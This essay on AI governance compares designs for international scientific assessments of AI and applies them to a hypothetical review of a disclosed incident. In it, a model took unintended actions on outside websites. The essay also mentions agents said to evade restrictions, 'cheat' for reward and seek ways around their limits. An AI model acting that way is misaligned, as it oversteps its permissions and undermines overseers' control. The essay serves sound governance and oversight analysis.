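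In the second design, standing expert panels answer requests from a decision-making body, as the ozone panels do. Edward Parson recommended TEAP as a model for climate policy. For AI, no body is in a position to send such requests. The yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance has no rules to tighten, so governments there have little reason to ask precise questions.

The third design has an independent chair and writers who report about once a year. The UK government chose it for the AI Safety Report, and within months 75 experts had contributed to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*. But no government has agreed to the findings, and much depends on whom one sponsor picks as chair.

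The fourth design combines the first and the third. Governments would approve a broad UN report, and independent scientists would write a narrow one on the risks of advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues proposed this in an August 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The design's main weakness is the link between the two reports. If the link is too loose, the reports may contradict each other without explanation, and if it is too tight, a quarrel at the UN could delay both.

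The UN's radiation committee, UNSCEAR, falls between these designs. According to Pouget and colleagues, governments commission its reports, supply data and review the drafts, but do not approve them. The General Assembly then passes resolutions acknowledging the reports, which gives the findings some official standing without requiring diplomats to negotiate the wording.

Pouget and colleagues doubt that this would work as well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable, the committee avoids economic benefits and safety standards, and only 31 countries belong to it. The first reason is good, since a committee used to a stable science might not keep up with AI. The others are weaker, because an AI committee could also leave out economic benefits, and the UN later gave its AI panel only 40 seats.

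### Carnegie's case for two reports

The Carnegie paper came out of a workshop that Carnegie and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024. It mainly argues that one body cannot meet all the demands on an AI assessment because those demands conflict. If many countries take part, more of them will accept the result, but the work will be slower. An assessment that relies on peer-reviewed research will miss the newest results, many of which companies keep private.

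Pouget and colleagues therefore divided the work between two reports. The UN report would cover benefits as well as risks and appear every few years. The independent report would appear at least once a year, and academics would have final say over its content. Governments might endorse its list of questions but would otherwise have little influence. The academics could then attempt forecasts and scenarios that would be hard to get diplomats to approve.

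The two teams would still cooperate. The UN could sign a memorandum asking for the yearly report to use in its own, and the teams could share some advisers, experts or staff. But the independent team would publish without waiting for the UN. The UN team would also look for other evidence on advanced AI, because states that had no part in the independent report might reject a UN text that relied on it too heavily.

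The independent report would need a permanent host, and Pouget and colleagues rated three candidates. They used "robustness" to mean the ability to keep working during political or commercial disputes.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of government AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
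| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The institutes had the closest contact with AI companies, but only ten countries and the EU had committed to creating one. The OECD had long experience producing yearly technical reports. However, most of its 38 members are rich countries, they generally decide by consensus, and China was unlikely to join as an equal. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body that coordinates scientific organisations, had fewer political enemies but often received its money one project at a time.

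Pouget and colleagues offered these ratings only as a starting point, and their rating of the network of institutes as robust now looks too generous. They based it partly on the network being small and technical, and they described its members as friendly to each other. The United States, a member, later declined to back the second edition of the AI Safety Report. None of the three candidates took over that report, which still has the kind of temporary secretariat that a permanent host was supposed to replace.

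### What the UN created instead

The General Assembly followed the advice on breadth but not on approval, so it created the kind of scientist-led UN report that Pouget and colleagues had warned against.

So far, it has not diluted the discussion of risk as they feared. The UN AI Panel's first brief was about loss of control, and critics complained that it paid this risk too much attention. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel chose an incident involving AI agents and then treated it mainly as a fault in the model.

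Pouget and colleagues' fear that the panel would lack legitimacy is harder to dismiss, because the United States voted against the panel's members. The American exit from IPBES suggests that government approval might not have prevented this opposition. Pouget and colleagues did write, however, that if only one process were possible, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most viable.

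AI therefore has two independent assessments but none that governments have approved. In its FAQ, the United Nations says the panel fills a gap that no existing body addresses, and contrasts the panel's work with "one-off reports". This is a little unfair to the AI Safety Report, which has had two full editions and also covers loss of control.

Governments had another proposal in front of them while they were negotiating. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to fit political and scientific work into one body. Robert Trager was also a core contributor to the Carnegie paper, so the two proposals are not the work of separate camps. The Oxford body would have three parts:

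- An Advisory Council of 40 states, elected for three years, would approve the experts and the annual report.
- An Expert Committee of 15 to 20 people without current ties to industry or government would write the annual report.
- Four working groups would cover capabilities and risks, wider impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development. Each could include up to three people with ties to industry.

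A single state could add a dissenting footnote to a sentence it disliked. Under the proposal's two-thirds rule, 27 of the 40 states could change the sentence against the experts' wishes, and 14 could stop the annual report. Morse and colleagues point to the 36-state council that governs civil aviation and the 35-state board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They say those bodies appoint experts, approve safety standards and advise on budgets. That is weak evidence that states could sensibly vote on whether a scientific claim is true.

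More usefully, the working groups could publish without the council. Each would report every six months and could write an extra report on an urgent subject. If two thirds of the group agreed, it would publish the draft at once, then a final version after consulting the Expert Committee. The council would vote only on the annual report, so political bargaining over it would not hold up an urgent finding.

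### Two reports with the same chair

Two assessments check each other only if a mistake in one is likely to appear as a disagreement with the other, so different people should judge the evidence for each. Yoshua Bengio makes the final decisions on the AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN AI Panel. If he gives too much weight to an experiment on deception by AI agents, he could do so in both assessments, although the panel's 39 other members could object. The panel also cites the AI Safety Report, so it can repeat the report's mistakes even without his involvement.

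The Carnegie proposal had less need for separate scientists. It recommended shared experts, but governments would have gone through the UN text themselves, so a very different group of readers would have had a chance to catch any error. The General Assembly removed that check when it dropped government approval. This made the second team of scientists more important, and it also matters more now that one man helps to lead both teams.

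Bengio also argues for policies. On 23 September 2026, two days after the panel's first brief, he told the UN Security Council that frontier AI should be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Many experts share that view, and scientists who join a panel keep the right to express it, but the panel's own reports must not prescribe policy. A government that opposes licensing can now suggest that the co-chair chose a remedy before the panel finished studying the problem.

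The overlap has advantages, since Bengio knows the literature on AI risk unusually well and can keep the two teams from duplicating work. One solution would be for somebody else to chair the next AI Safety Report. If he keeps both jobs, one of the panel's vice-chairs (the UN General Assembly allows up to three) could lead its work on subjects the AI Safety Report also covers. Each team could also publish a list of findings on which the two disagree. If the lists were still empty after several years, readers would have reason to doubt that the teams were checking for disagreements.

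### One incident under every design

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on outside websites. Suppose that experts in China accept that these incidents happened, but suspect that the company missed others and are unconvinced by its explanation of the cause. A rival could raise the same doubts about any company that investigates itself.

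**Raising the question.** At a body with IPBES's rules, China could submit a request but would have to wait for the Plenary to commission the work. Under the ozone rules, the parties would have to agree on a request together. They would probably ask about all developers of such models, just as their decisions on CFC-11 applied to every party. The United States would find this easier to accept, and the answer might be more useful, since other companies may have had similar incidents. The AI Safety Report and the UN panel could address the question without a request. A Chinese diplomat could still raise it with the panel's co-chairs when they brief the General Assembly.

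The company has detailed logs of what its model did. The owners of the websites may also have logs, which are the closest equivalent to the air samples that exposed the CFC-11 emissions because the company does not control them. The owners' logs are much less complete, because each owner sees only the traffic to one site. An owner may also not recognise that traffic as coming from an AI agent, so the company would first have to reveal which sites were involved.

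None of the designs would give assessors a right to the company's logs. IPBES reviewers could read them in confidence, but only if the company agreed to admit reviewers from many countries. On an ozone-style panel, a small temporary group could examine them, and a Chinese expert in the group could tell colleagues at home whether the company's account was fair. UNSCEAR gets its data from governments, so under its arrangement the logs would probably have to come through the US government. Pouget and colleagues pointed out that the first AI Safety Report had no way to use private data. If that is still so, the report could only repeat the company's account and state that nobody outside the company had confirmed it.

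The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI set the closest precedent when it examined the Hugging Face breach. Its paper *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* drew on disclosures by both the developer and the victim, and on an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. For the October disclosure, the panel could ask two or three members, including one of its two Chinese members, to read the logs at the company's office. The company might decline, and American officials might object. In February the US representative refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies", the Inquirer reported.

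**Writing the finding.** The authors would have to decide whether to make the model or the company the subject of the sentence. "The model evaded its restrictions" and "the company tested a model on the live internet without adequate restrictions" could both be true of the same event. Tucker and colleagues criticise the UN panel for preferring the first kind of sentence. They argue that such wording moves blame from the company to the software, and that agents' written reasoning shows only what text is plausible given their training and the situation. The panel had warned that words such as "cheat" were shorthand, but it later wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward.

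They have a point about the language, since logs don't record an agent's willingness. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did address the company's part, calling neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" of the incident in its press release. The two explanations also call for different remedies. Better containment would deal with careless testing, but it might not be enough if training regularly produces agents that look for ways around their limits. The safest finding for rival governments would first describe the actions, then give the evidence for each explanation, and leave liability to courts.

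The designs differ most in what China could do if it still disagreed. In an IPBES-style Plenary, China or the United States could hold up the whole summary until the other members changed the sentence, so the approved text might mention only "reported incidents" and leave out the number. China's nominee to the AI Safety Report could attach a note of dissent, but the United States had no nominee on the 2026 list. In the Oxford design, either country could add a footnote if it had a seat on the council. The UN panel has no formal place for a government's objection, so China would have to complain at the General Assembly or persuade a panel member.

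| Design | Who decides to take up the case | Who can block the finding | Likely publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments approve the summary (IPBES rules) | The Plenary | Any member government | Second half of 2028 at the earliest |
| Expert panels answer requests (ozone rules) | The parties, or the panel on its own initiative | No government, once the work has begun | September 2027 |
| Governments review but do not approve (UNSCEAR) | Governments | The committee's scientists | Autumn 2027 |
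| Independent chair and writers (AI Safety Report) | The Chair | The Chair | December 2026 as an update, or about February 2027 in a full edition |
| Two coordinated reports (Carnegie) | The independent authors, then governments for the UN report | The independent authors, then any government | About February 2027, then about 2030 |
| Council and experts (Oxford) | A working group | The working group; for the annual report, 14 of 40 states | January 2027 as a draft, then May 2027 |
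| UN AI Panel as it exists | The panel | The panel | December 2026, then May 2027 |

These dates are estimates. The IPBES date assumes that the panel keeps its present calendar and completes a fast-track assessment much more quickly than its first one. The ozone date assumes that the parties agreed on a request at their meeting in November 2026, only a month after the disclosure. If they did not, the answer would probably come in September 2028. The UNSCEAR date assumes a request in late 2026 and one round of government comments. The February dates assume that the AI Safety Report keeps to its yearly schedule.

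The December date for the UN panel has better support. The panel published its first brief about two months after the OpenAI agents' activity ended in July, and two months after Anthropic's disclosure would be early December. But METR's investigation came out in August, before the first brief, and the panel might have no comparable source this time. A December brief could then report little more than the company's account and a list of what outsiders could not check.

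That could still be useful if the panel revised the brief when better evidence arrived. It has promised to post new versions of its first brief at the same address and list the earlier ones. China's experts could read in December that the number of incidents was unconfirmed, and find out in the spring whether anyone had compared the company's logs with the websites' logs.

The Carnegie design would also let readers see what governments had removed from the UN report. Governments might take out the number of incidents around 2030, but it would have appeared in the independent report three years earlier, and readers could compare the two. At IPBES, readers can sometimes make this comparison using the chapters, but few officials read those. A short yearly report would make it easier.

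The nationality of the company also matters. Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered the brief on OpenAI's agents in *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) without an opposing view. Both companies in that case were American. If the same thing happened at a Chinese company, American experts would be the ones to doubt the account, and the panel would have to get the logs from that company. The panel's first brief on a Chinese incident will be a better test of its independence than another brief on an American company.

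### What AI tools could speed up

Assessment writers spend much of their time finding papers and deciding which ones matter, and AI tools can do part of this work. In its July 2026 report, the UN panel states that AI may have reduced the work of screening literature by roughly 60% in some settings. The figure appears to come from a study in dentistry, where the questions are usually narrower than whether AI is becoming harder to control.

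*Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2026) considers how such tools would affect a much larger assessment. The IPCC's last full round ran from 2015 to 2023, involved more than 700 selected authors and produced about 8,000 pages. The paper examines three tasks: finding literature, assessing and summarising it, and explaining the finished report to readers. It then describes four futures, which differ in how far people trust AI and how much of the work AI does by itself.

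Buck and colleagues' main concern is that the IPCC does more than summarise papers. Hundreds of scientists reach a shared view by arguing with each other, and governments then agree on a summary. An AI tool might write a better summary in an afternoon, but no government would have agreed to it. If AI agents did most of the drafting, Buck and colleagues expect that authors would become checkers and managers of software. Those authors might find it harder to defend a sentence that a diplomat challenged.

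How useful the saved time is would depend on the assessment's design. If the UN panel spent five of the 17 weeks before its first report on finding and sorting papers, a 60% saving would have given it three extra weeks, which it could have used to consult outside experts. The same three weeks would make no difference at IPBES if the authors then had to wait for the next Plenary. AI tools could also sort thousands of review comments at IPBES and help translate the summary, but governments would still need time to read it and argue over it.

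Translation may be the strongest reason to use these tools. Buck and colleagues cite a survey in which non-native English speakers needed 91% more time to read papers and 51% more time to write them. Better translation would help many members of the UN panel and let authors use Chinese-language research that English-speaking colleagues might otherwise miss.

The choice of tool could create a new dispute between rival powers. Buck and colleagues warn that delegations relying on American or Chinese technology may get results that reflect the technology's origin. They also expect groups with an agenda to produce "shadow versions" of reports from the same literature. A government unhappy with an AI assessment could publish its own within days and claim that a superior model had written it. For AI assessors, unlike climate scientists, the companies that make the best tools are also the companies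 under assessment. An author should not rely on a developer's model to decide which papers about that developer's failures are worth reading.

At the IPCC, any general policy on AI tools needs the consensus of member governments. The UN AI Panel writes most of its own procedures, so it could set rules much sooner. For example, it could publish its search terms, run each search with an American and a Chinese model, and have people examine the papers that only one model selected.

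Little of this would help with the October incident, at least at first, because few papers about it would exist. But the company's logs might run to millions of lines, and AI tools are well suited to reading them. American and Chinese reviewers could each use a model they trusted to search the same logs for unreported actions, then go through the differences together. They would need the company to give them access first, but could then finish in days.
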